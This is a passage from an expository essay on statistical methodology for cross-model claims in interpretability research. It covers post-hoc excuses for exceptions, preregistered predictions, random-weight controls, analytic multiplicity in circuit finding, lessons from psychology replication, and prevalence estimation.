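The reason for excluding the two GPT-2 models is weaker. In many of their trials, removing the direction at the handoff layer increased the separation, which Henry treated as a separate fault that makes the scores meaningless. But the comparison scores each layer by how much removing the direction there reduces the separation, so the handoff layer will nearly always score worse in a model with this fault. Using the fault as grounds for exclusion is therefore close to excluding models because of their results.

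### GPT-2, OPT and the smallest models

In May, Henry attributed the failure of the smallest GPT-2 to its depth. It has 12 layers, so its handoff layer is next to the output, where removing a direction might interfere with predicting the next word. But GPT-2 medium has the same fault with 24 layers, and two other 12-layer models, Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, don't have it. Pythia-160M was already in the May collection, so its results could have cast doubt on the explanation then. Henry now says the fault seems specific to the GPT-2 family and has no known mechanism.

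OPT-6.7B had looked like an exception in an even earlier analysis with fewer passages, winning only 7 of 17 concepts. Henry suggested that directions in OPT rotate unusually little, which would leave the handoff layer nothing to improve. With 250 pairs per concept, the model won 13 of 17 and no longer looked like an exception. The May version still described low rotation as a real property of OPT, although its table showed slightly more rotation than average in both OPT models. Henry withdrew that claim in August.

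Model size was another possible explanation for the exceptions. The May version suggested that the method worked less well below a threshold of around 400 to 500 million parameters. In an interim draft, after the attention split failed, Henry made this the main explanation for where the method fails. It did not hold either, because although the handoff layer still won only 47% of trials in models below 500 million parameters, it won 76% to 88% of concepts in three of the seven models in that range.

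### The falsification criterion

According to the May version, systematic failure in models with a lot of rotation would falsify the method. If the peak is a bad place to measure because the direction is still rotating, the handoff layer should help most in those models. Henry wrote that no such systematic failure occurred, although the smallest GPT-2 had more rotation than any other model and was the clearest failure.

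In August, Henry acknowledged that the criterion had been met and then explained away. The two GPT-2 models with the most rotation had each won only 1 of 17 concepts, and Henry still excused them because of a fault in their measurements. But Henry conceded a third case, Pythia-70M, which has above-average rotation, won 7 of 17 concepts and shows no such fault.

This concession is to Henry's credit, but the criterion was too vague to be much of a test. It did not specify how much rotation was enough, how many concepts a model had to lose, or how many models had to fail. Pythia-70M's 7 wins out of 17 are hardly a systematic failure, since a fair coin would give 7 or fewer 31% of the time. Whether the model meets the criterion also depends on the average cosine across models, which rose from 0.233 in May to 0.285 in August, partly because Henry changed how to combine the regions. Pythia-70M's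 own cosine barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.249, so by the August standard of above-average rotation, it would not have met the criterion in May.

### Seven predictions recorded in advance

Preregistration is meant to prevent this kind of adjustment. Henry published seven predictions on a personal website on 5 April 2026, before running the full analysis for *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), the companion paper that introduced the regions. The paper's August version confirmed none of them.

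| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept works best in the middle of its region | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider regions | Exploratory, with only six concepts |
| Separation declines in late layers because of the output vocabulary | Not testable as stated |
| Regions in different models match best at corresponding depths | Deferred |
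| Early peaks reflect single words, later ones combinations of words | Not supported |
| Having several peaks depends on architecture, not size | Indeterminate |

Three predictions failed and four remain unresolved. A larger companion study with 17 concepts rated the first three as partially supported. That rating is fairly easy to reach because it covers results that went in the predicted direction even though the stated mechanism or size was wrong.

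Two of the verdicts had been more favourable in May. Henry had counted the prediction about corresponding depths as supported because all 563 trials were positive, but later judged that it needed a proper null baseline. In a new analysis, the median rank correlation between a model's order of concept formation and the overall order fell from 0.47 to 0.05. It rises to 0.43 if a concept's main region is defined by the highest peak instead of the highest combined score. Henry reported the lower figure as the main result because it follows the paper's final definition of a main region. Without a commitment to one definition, the choice between them could have decided the verdict.

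The preregistration was imperfect because no outside registry holds a dated copy and Henry had already seen that some models have several peaks, which influenced the design of the region-detection method. Even so, the written predictions made it possible to tell which findings came first.

After the first prediction failed, Henry proposed that older models such as Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT store a concept redundantly across many layers, while newer ones such as Qwen and Gemma concentrate it in a few. The May version implied that a model's type could be predicted from its regions before any removal experiment. In August, Henry kept the two types as a finding but presented the claim about predicting them as only a hypothesis, because nobody had tested it on models held out from the analysis. Henry also noted that the types coincide with older and newer designs, so some other difference between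 the designs could explain them.

### An explanation tested within one training recipe

A better way to explain exceptions is to compare models that differ in fewer respects. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) does this for a property called observability. When a language model makes a confident mistake, its output gives no warning, but its internal activations might. Carmichael trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer to recognise tokens that the model predicts worse than its confidence suggests. Observability is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations. An observability of 0.15 or less counts as effectively no signal.

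The Pythia models share a training corpus, a tokenizer and a general training procedure, although learning rate and batch size vary with model size.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated data | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
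| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

The three low scores belong to the three models with 24 layers and 16 heads. Size does not explain them, because the 1B model lies between the 410M and 1.4B models and has a normal score. Neither does width, since the 1B and 1.4B models have the same width. But no other model in the table has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show whether the layer count, the head count, or only the combination matters.

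Carmichael also followed two models through training. The 1.4B model scored 0.314 after 1,000 steps, then lost most of that score while it kept improving at predicting text. The 1B model's score also dipped but recovered. The 1.4B model's design, with 24 layers and 16 heads, can therefore produce the signal, but something later in training removes most of it.

The statistical test is weaker than the design. Without the deduplicated copy, there are 28 possible pairs among the eight Pythia models, and the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads is further below the rest than any other pair. Carmichael gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036, which is correct only if the grouping was fixed before the scores were known. If a researcher picks the two lowest models afterwards, their gap is always the largest of the 28. A fairer p-value is the probability that the two lowest models would share a configuration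 by chance. Two of the 28 pairs share one, the 24-layer pair and the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which both have 32 layers and 32 heads, so the probability is 2/28, or 7%. The deduplicated model strengthens the case somewhat, but it is closely related to the 1.4B model.

Each score also comes from a single training run. Carmichael varied the probe's seed seven times, which shows that the measurement is precise but not that a retrained model would have the same score. Trott's experiments on attention heads included nine seeds of Pythia-410M, which could be used to test this. If configuration is responsible for the low scores, all nine should score low.

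Carmichael then found low scores in other families, but not in the models that the Pythia result would suggest. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and 16 heads, yet all four sizes of GPT-2 score between 0.29 and 0.30. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.093 and Mistral 7B scores 0.313, although both have 32 layers, 32 heads and the same width. Carmichael concluded that configuration matters within a recipe and that the recipe determines which configurations lose the signal. The paper's title is therefore too broad, but the paper does separate the controlled result from the comparisons between families.

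This narrower conclusion also has a weakness, because any new pattern of low scores would fit the claim that every recipe has its own vulnerable configurations. The claim can be tested only when someone can predict which configurations will fail under a recipe before measuring them.

### When an explanation of an exception is legitimate

Researchers can reasonably look for the cause of an exception after seeing it, and many good hypotheses start that way. The explanation becomes evidence when it correctly predicts results in models nobody has examined. Psychologists face the same issue when they attribute a failed replication to a hidden moderator, an unmeasured difference between the original study and the replication.

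The attention-type split can be judged by this standard because Henry added six models after proposing it. Four had multi-head attention and should have favoured the handoff layer, and three did. Two had grouped-query attention and should not have favoured it, but both did. The explanation was therefore right about three of the six models, while predicting that every model would favour the handoff layer would have been right about five.

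Correctly predicting failures is stronger evidence for an explanation than correctly predicting successes, because failures are rarer. The handoff layer won on most concepts in 21 of 29 models, so five models picked at random would all be successes about 20% of the time, while three picked at random would all be failures only about 2% of the time. An explanation that correctly predicted three new failures would therefore be worth taking seriously, if the three models came from different families. It should also predict which similar models will not fail. For example, if sliding-window attention had been the cause, the first Mistral 7B, which has it, should have been an exception, and later versions without it should not.

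The supposed cause of the failure must also be measurable without looking at the result. Disagreement between two halves of the data meets this condition, but a removal that backfires does not. Until an explanation has passed such a test, the exception still counts as a failure when estimating prevalence. All 8 of the 29 models in which the handoff layer did not win most concepts therefore still count as failures, however plausible the reasons for excluding some of them.

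## Untrained networks and alternative analyses as controls

A property found in every model in a study may still have nothing to do with what the models learned. The architecture may produce it regardless of the weights, or the method of analysis may find it in almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples of such findings and proposes a way to test for them.

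### The salmon and the random BERT

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a signal that changed while the photographs were shown. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight passes in that many tests, and smoothing the images makes chance passes appear in clusters. After correction for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even at a lenient level of 25%. In a later journal paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 studies in one leading journal had skipped such a correction.

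*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. The experiment averaged BERT's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. As in the fMRI study of a dead salmon, the error is running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, such a correction should remove these results.

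A probe, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. This needn't be luck. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so the average over a sentence contains traces of its words, and sentences containing "awful" are mostly negative. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment. A permutation baseline would not reveal this, because the relationship between activations and sentiment is real.

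### Explanations as estimates

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against alternatives. The researcher first specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. If *q* is a question, the best explanation *e* is the one that minimises

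*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted by *e*),

where *D* measures the error. There may be no single best explanation. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. More questions can separate them. If a researcher sets A to 1 by hand, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still follows the input.

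To test whether a result depends on training, the researcher runs the same method on networks with random weights and calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled data. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 5%.

In the test with 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage grew in the later layers and 1,000 sentences could be too few to confirm a modest gain. The test compares one trained BERT with untrained copies and provides no evidence about other trained models, so the result still counts as one model for a universality claim.

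### What to randomise

A random-weight control removes only what was learned in the weights that the researcher randomises. In another experiment in the same paper, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The controls kept the model's learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. Most of the location information was therefore already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings are also learned, the control measures what the later layers add but doesn't show how much of the information comes from training as a whole.

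Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models randomised in several ways. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then tried to identify from it where the feature was active. In many settings the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially at larger sizes. They failed only when the researchers replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector.

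Trained and random models did differ on another measurement, how closely features were tied to particular tokens. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models features became less token-specific in later layers. A claim that language models universally contain interpretable features would therefore hold for untrained models too, but a claim about features that generalise over many words might not.

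The same control gives conflicting results for similarity between models. Usama and Chang (2026, *Convergence Without Understanding*) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They concluded that much of the convergence comes from architecture. But with a width of 4,096 and 800 inputs, ordinary CKA can be as high as 0.84 even between unrelated activations. This baseline is probably lower for trained models, whose activations tend to vary mostly in a few directions, so the untrained models may not really be more alike.

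*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports alignment 30 to 100 times higher between trained encoders than between randomly initialised ones. Architecture can still influence which trained models are most similar. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) found that the overlap of nearest neighbours between untrained networks predicted the overlap after training, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision-model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text-model families. The same families recur in many pairs, so the 63 pairs amount to far fewer independent comparisons.

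### Effective depth

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total after layer 20 contains everything the first 19 layers added, so neighbouring layers should look similar even if they compute different things. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarised this similarity in one number. For a model with *L* layers, let ρ(*k*) be the average CKA between layers that are *k* apart. The effective depth is

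*D*<sub>eff</sub> = *L* / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*L*) ρ(*k*)),

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *L* − 1. It is *L* if all the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of layers had the same similarity *r*, it would equal *L*/(1 + (*L* − 1)*r*), which is also the effective sample size of a single family of *L* models.

Gahtan and colleagues compared each model with an idealised one in which every layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others. The CKA between an earlier layer *i* and a later layer *j* is then *i*/*j*. Summed over all pairs of layers, this comes to *L*(*L* − 1)/4, so the denominator is (*L* + 1)/2 and

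*D*<sub>eff</sub> = 2*L*/(*L* + 1).

Effective depth is always below 2. It would be only 1.97 even for a 64-layer model whose layers all do something different, so a low value does not mean that most layers do nothing.

In 15 of 16 language models, effective depth was lower still, by 21% to 44%. The exception was Gemma-3-12b, which was about 18% above the reference. Gahtan and colleagues suspected that unusually large activations at the first token had distorted the measurement. They rescaled every token's activations to the same length in all 16 models, and effective depth then fell below the reference in every one. Applying such a correction to every model is better than applying it only to the exception.

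The 16 models come from only six families. If they were independent random draws, 15 passes would put the lower limit on prevalence at 74%. Counting each family once gives five passes out of six and a limit of 42%.

Gahtan and colleagues then measured nine of the architectures with random weights, using five seeds for seven of them. They reported effective depth divided by the number of layers. The table converts this back to effective depth, with the shortfall from the reference in brackets.

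| Architecture | Layers | Random weights, mean of five seeds | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 1.19 (37%) | 1.12 (40%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.16 (40%) | 1.18 (39%) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.14 (41%) | 1.18 (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.50 (23%) | 1.12 (42%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1.41 (27%) | 1.18 (39%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.39 (29%) | 1.35 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.11 (43%) | 1.50 (23%) |

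Networks with random weights also show the main pattern. All seven architectures are below the reference without training, as are the two smaller Qwen3.5 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested with one random seed each. The number of trained models below the reference is therefore no evidence that training put them there.

Random weights do not reproduce the size of the shortfall. Dividing effective depth by the number of layers makes any difference between trained and random networks look small. Gahtan and colleagues emphasise that the two ratios never differ by more than 0.018, but in the 24-layer model with the largest gap, that is a difference of 0.43 in effective depth, out of a range of only 0.92 from identical layers to the reference. Training nearly halved the shortfall in Llama and nearly doubled it in Qwen3.5-4B. Across the seven architectures, the trained and random shortfalls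 have a correlation of −0.39, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Architecture explains why effective depth is low, but in this sample it doesn't explain which trained models have the lowest values.

The ratio barely varied across random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, and the trained value lay outside the seeds' range in all seven cases. Training clearly changes effective depth. However, each architecture had only one trained model, so the size of the change could vary between training runs.

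### Real properties of untrained networks

Low effective depth can be a real property of transformers even though random networks also have it. It follows largely from adding each layer's output to a running total, so it may well hold for nearly all transformers built this way, which would make it more universal than most learned features. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that their random transformers may preserve or amplify sparse structure in the input, and that an autoencoder could describe that simple computation correctly.

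Untrained networks can even resemble the brain. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small networks with brain scans of three people and found that untrained networks matched the early visual cortex at least as well as trained ones. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) attributes this to the design of convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image. The similarity is slight, with a correlation of 0.053 for the untrained network, but if it holds up, we can learn something from it about architecture and vision.

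Properties that also appear in untrained networks are real and may be universal, but finding them in trained networks is no evidence of what those networks learned. The Platonic hypothesis explains similarity between models by what they learn about the world, so this matters much more for it than for a claim that all transformers have a certain geometry.

The control can also mislead when trained and untrained networks have similar scores, because they may reach those scores for different reasons, as in Mahner and colleagues' vision models. A probe may also miss what training changed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that a network trained to design molecules predicted their drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for an untrained copy, even though only the trained network could generate good molecules.

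A representational property can be only partly learned. In three language models, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found that an overall pattern in the activations was still present with random weights, but individual dimensions with a clear meaning were not. Researchers can also change what the networks learn. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), assigning models different training languages changed the geometry of their outputs across several architectures. This is more direct evidence of learning than a difference between trained and random-weight networks.

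### Thousands of defensible analyses

Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had undergone further training on example answers. A random dictionary detected it equally well (*z* = −16.4, compared with −15.9 for the trained one). The effect on the model was therefore real, but it wasn't evidence about the autoencoder's learned features. This control used only one random dictionary, so others might do worse.

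A broader check is to repeat the analysis in every reasonable way, as Henry did on a small scale with eight combinations of model lists and statistics. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this on a much larger scale for circuits in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation of high-risk systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

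Before the main sweep, Mahale preregistered seven analytic choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to switch off the rest of the network, and which metric to evaluate the result with. Every option came from a published implementation. One search method crashed every time. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each of these circuits into a claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

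The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different claims. If *N* analyses produce claims and *n*<sub>*c*</sub> of them make claim *c*, it is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*<sub>*c*</sub>(*n*<sub>*c*</sub> − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

For example, if six of ten analyses place a circuit in the early layers and four place it in the late layers, 24 of the 45 pairs of analyses give different locations, so the flip rate is 0.53. Mahale's analyses produced nine different claims, and the highest possible flip rate with nine claims is about 0.89.

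| Held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7316 | – |
| Evaluation metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Method of switching off components | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Search method | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |
| Circuit size | 0.2746 | 0.4570 |

The most common claim, made by 41% of the analyses, was that the circuit is large and in the early layers. The second most common, made by 28%, was that it is small and in the late layers. Metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but agreeing on one reduced the flip rate by less than a fifth. The easiest robustness check, drawing a new sample of prompts, would have revealed almost none of the problem.

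The overall flip rate probably overstates how much the analyses conflict. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits of such different sizes are hardly answers to the same question. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27. But this average includes the circuits with 5,000 or more connections, all of which led to the same claim. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58, so analysts would still often disagree about where the circuit is.

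### One analysis for each model

Most cross-model studies analyse each model in only one way. If different research groups use different methods, a disagreement between two models is weak evidence that the models differ, because two analyses of the same GPT-2 model can easily disagree too. Using one method for all the models removes this source of disagreement, but then the models may agree because of the method.

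In Mahale's random baseline, randomly chosen circuits with 1,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, because a circuit that large has connections to every attention head and every other component. A researcher who used circuits of this size in ten models of this design would find the same result in all ten, even if the circuits were random. Adding models would not fix the problem, because the study would still have tried only one analysis.

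Repeating each model's analysis with several methods would help separate properties of the models from artifacts of the analysis. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes a version of this for single models, recording how often each connection appears across a set of analyses and keeping those that recur. The result depends on which analyses are included, and a connection that appears in all of them could still reflect an assumption the analyses share.

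Mahale's study covers one model and one task, so it can't show how much the choice of analysis would change a comparison between models. A method might rank models consistently even if its description of each one is unreliable. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, including what would count as a failure to replicate, but has not yet run it.

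## How other sciences test whether a finding is general

Psychologists, neuroscientists and linguists also try to draw conclusions about a wider population from limited samples. Over decades they have learned how this goes wrong, and most of the methods they developed in response also work for neural networks.

### Repeating 100 psychology studies

For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials where available and samples meant to give high power. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

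The replications had an estimated average power of 92%, so 89 of the 97 originally significant effects should have been significant again. Only 35 were, as Kunert (2016) noted in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*. But power depends on effect size, and a study with a 92% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.403 has only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.197. A 36% success rate is therefore about what we would expect if every effect were real but half as large as reported. The success rate alone can't distinguish this from a mixture of real and absent effects, though a mixture is more likely because the replication effects varied a lot.

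Kunert found that an effect was no more trustworthy when the original paper had already shown it more than once. This is a warning for universality studies, in which one team usually tests all the models with the same code and analytic choices.

Other fields have had higher replication rates. In a similar project in experimental economics, 61% of 18 findings replicated, according to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* (2025).

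### Hidden moderators

A replication can fail even if the original finding was right, because the effect may depend on a hidden moderator, such as the participants' culture, that differed between the two studies. Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) rated how much the result of each study in the 100 replications was likely to depend on context, and found that studies with higher ratings replicated less often (correlation −0.23, p = 0.024).

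Inbar replied the same year, in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, that the correlation came from combining two fields. Social psychology studies were rated more context-dependent than cognitive psychology studies and replicated less often (28% against 53%). Within each field the correlation was close to zero (−0.08 for social psychology and −0.04 for cognitive psychology).

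Van Bavel's group checked whether the effect of context differed between the fields and found that it did not. Inbar pointed out that this is the wrong check, because an effect that is absent from both fields doesn't differ between them. Inbar accepted that cognitive psychology might replicate better because it depends less on context. But the fields also differ in other ways, such as how often they test the same people under every condition, so we can't tell from these data which difference matters. Henry's split by attention type had the same weakness, because all the grouped-query models that failed came from one family.

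A more direct test is to repeat the same study in many places. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 findings, each in about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated. Results depended more on which effect the researchers tested than on where they tested it. They varied little between laboratory and online settings, or between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. This is evidence against explaining the failures by differences between samples. If that explanation were right, an effect that failed overall should have appeared in some samples and not in others.

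This is good evidence against hidden moderators as a general excuse, but it has limits. *Under my umbrella* (2025) notes that studies with a fixed procedure give a low estimate of how much an effect can vary, because changing the strength of the treatment would usually add variation. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) questions whether the methods used so far could have revealed cultural differences. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) showed in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that the flexibility replicators commonly have in design and analysis makes it easy to produce a false failure to replicate.

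Retraining a model from new seeds is like replicating an experiment with a fixed procedure, so it too underestimates how much a property can vary.

### Why counting passes misleads

Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, use the term "vote counting" for tallying significant results and siding with the majority. Hedges and Olkin criticised the method in *Vote Counting Methods in Research Synthesis* (1980). The main problem, as Viechtbauer (2016) summarised it in a talk on meta-analysis, is that vote counting fails to find a real effect when the studies have low statistical power, even as the number of studies grows without limit.

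When an effect is real, adding studies can make it less likely that most of them are significant. If each study has 40% power, the chance that most are significant is 16% with 12 studies but only 2% with 100, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 40% as the number of studies grows.

The problem is worse for universality claims, which usually require more than a majority. Suppose all 12 models in a study have a property and each test has 60% power. On average about 7 models will pass, and all 12 will pass only 0.6<sup>12</sup> = 0.2% of the time. There is a 92% chance that at least three will fail and wrongly look like exceptions. For an even chance that all 12 pass, each test would need 94% power.

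Testing each model on more data increases power, but if a pass means exceeding a cut-off and the models' true scores lie on both sides of it, some will fail however precisely the researcher measures them. The number of passes then depends mainly on where the cut-off is, as with the universal neurons in GPT-2.

### Predicting the score of the next model

Meta-analysts instead estimate the size of the effect in each study and how much the true size varies between studies. In the usual model, true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about μ, while a prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new study should lie:

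μ̂ ± *t*√(τ<sup>2</sup> + SE<sup>2</sup>),

where μ̂ is the estimated mean, SE is its standard error, and *t* is about 2.2 for a 95% interval from 12 studies.

Suppose 12 independent models average 0.40 on a measure where 0 means the property is absent. Their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The standard error of the mean is √((0.20<sup>2</sup> + 0.10<sup>2</sup>)/12), or about 0.065.

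| Interval | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.26 to 0.54 | The average score in the population |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.06 to 0.86 | The true score of the next model |

The average is clearly above zero, but the next model could easily show no effect. Testing more models would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval would shrink only to about 0.01 to 0.79, because its remaining width reflects real differences between models. A universality claim is about untested models, so the prediction interval is more relevant.

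The interval depends on an estimate of τ, which is rough with a dozen models. If the models are related, the calculation should use the effective sample size instead of the number of models. The interval also assumes a normal distribution, which fits badly if some models have the property and others lack it entirely.

Researchers sometimes have to borrow a value of τ from other studies. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) compared each original experiment with one replication, so it could not directly measure how much true effects varied. It instead used a standard deviation of 0.21 from psychology projects that had repeated the same study at many sites. This hardly changed the conclusions, because the experiments' standard errors were much larger.

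### From an average to a prevalence

Brain-imaging researchers often train a classifier to tell from a person's brain activity which of two kinds of picture they are seeing. If the activity contains no information about the pictures, the classifier will be right 50% of the time. For years, the standard way to generalise from a sample of people was to test whether the classifier's average accuracy across them was above 50%.

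*Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) showed that this test supports a much weaker conclusion than researchers had assumed. A person's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but their true accuracy cannot, because information cannot be negative. The true average can therefore be 50% only if every person's true accuracy is 50%. Rejecting that possibility shows that some people have the effect, but not that it is typical.

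The same applies to many measures of neural networks. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time in three of 12 models and 50% of the time in the other nine. The average is 60%, which is significantly above the chance level of 50% (one-sided t-test, p = 0.04), although three-quarters of the models lack the property. In simulations, Allefeld and colleagues also found that the more people differed from one another, the easier it was to get a significant average.

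Their alternative is to estimate prevalence directly, starting from the weakest result in the sample. Let *p* be the p-value of the weakest of *N* results. If the prevalence were γ, a randomly chosen person would do at least this well with a probability of at most γ + (1 − γ)*p*. The chance that all *N* people do so is at most this probability to the power of *N*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for γ gives a lower limit of

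γ<sub>0</sub> = (0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup> − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

When *p* is zero, the formula gives the first section's limit for a clean record. Allowing *p* to be above zero removes that limit's assumption that a model without the property never passes.

| Models, all passing | Limit if *p* = 0 | Limit if *p* = 0.05 | Limit if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 45% | none |
| 12 | 78% | 77% | 56% |
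| 29 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Once every model passes at the 5% level, stricter tests hardly raise the limit, and raising it much further requires more models. Allefeld and colleagues applied the method to 12 people who had looked at pictures of objects. The highest limit they could have reached was 78%, but in practice it was 70% because even ten million shuffles of the data could not produce a small enough p-value.

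Allefeld and colleagues propose calling an effect typical if most of the population has it. Five independent models that all pass at the 5% level are enough to show this. No sample can show that every member has the effect, so they regard that goal as unattainable.

### Allowing for false passes

The method based on the weakest result is of little use when some models fail. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler approach in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, which starts from the number of passes. If a test has a false-pass rate of *a* and always detects the effect when it is present, the expected share of passes is γ + (1 − γ)*a*. If *k* of *n* people pass, the estimated prevalence is therefore

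γ̂ = (*k*/*n* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

In *Concurrent perception of competing predictions*, 24 of 45 people reported a visual illusion significantly often. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the estimated prevalence is (0.533 − 0.05)/0.95, or 51%. There is a 96% probability that the true value is between 35% and 66%.

The correction grows as false passes become more common. In Henry's collection, the handoff layer did better than the other layer on most of the 17 concepts in 21 of 29 models, or 72%. A model in which neither layer was better would pass this test half the time, so the estimated prevalence is (0.724 − 0.5)/0.5, or 45%.

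No real test detects every effect. If the test's power is *b*, the 1 in the denominator becomes *b*. For 7 passes out of 12, the estimate is 56% with perfect power and 97% with 60% power. Power is rarely known, because it depends on how large the effect is in each model. Ince and colleagues therefore assume perfect power and interpret the result as the share of the population in which this test would correctly detect the effect, which is a conservative estimate of the share that has it.

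The method suits neural networks for two reasons. First, researchers can repeat the estimate at every possible cut-off and plot prevalence against effect size, so they do not have to rely on one arbitrary threshold. Second, the effect can occur in a different place in each person. A researcher could therefore search all the layers of each model, correct for the number of layers, and count the models in which at least one layer passes. The resulting claim would be that the property exists somewhere in most models. Trott's results on previous-token heads would support only that claim.

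*Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (2022) states that the method applies directly to deep neural networks. The formula can be applied to them, but it assumes independent draws from a population, which is reasonable for people recruited separately and usually wrong for models. Ince and colleagues also argue that testing each person separately protects against false findings, because an analysis with a 1 in 20 chance of a false pass would falsely pass both of two people only 1 time in 400. This protection requires the errors to be independent, and if the analysis itself creates the result, as with Mahale's large random circuits, every model will pass.

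### "All", "at least *u*" and "at least one"

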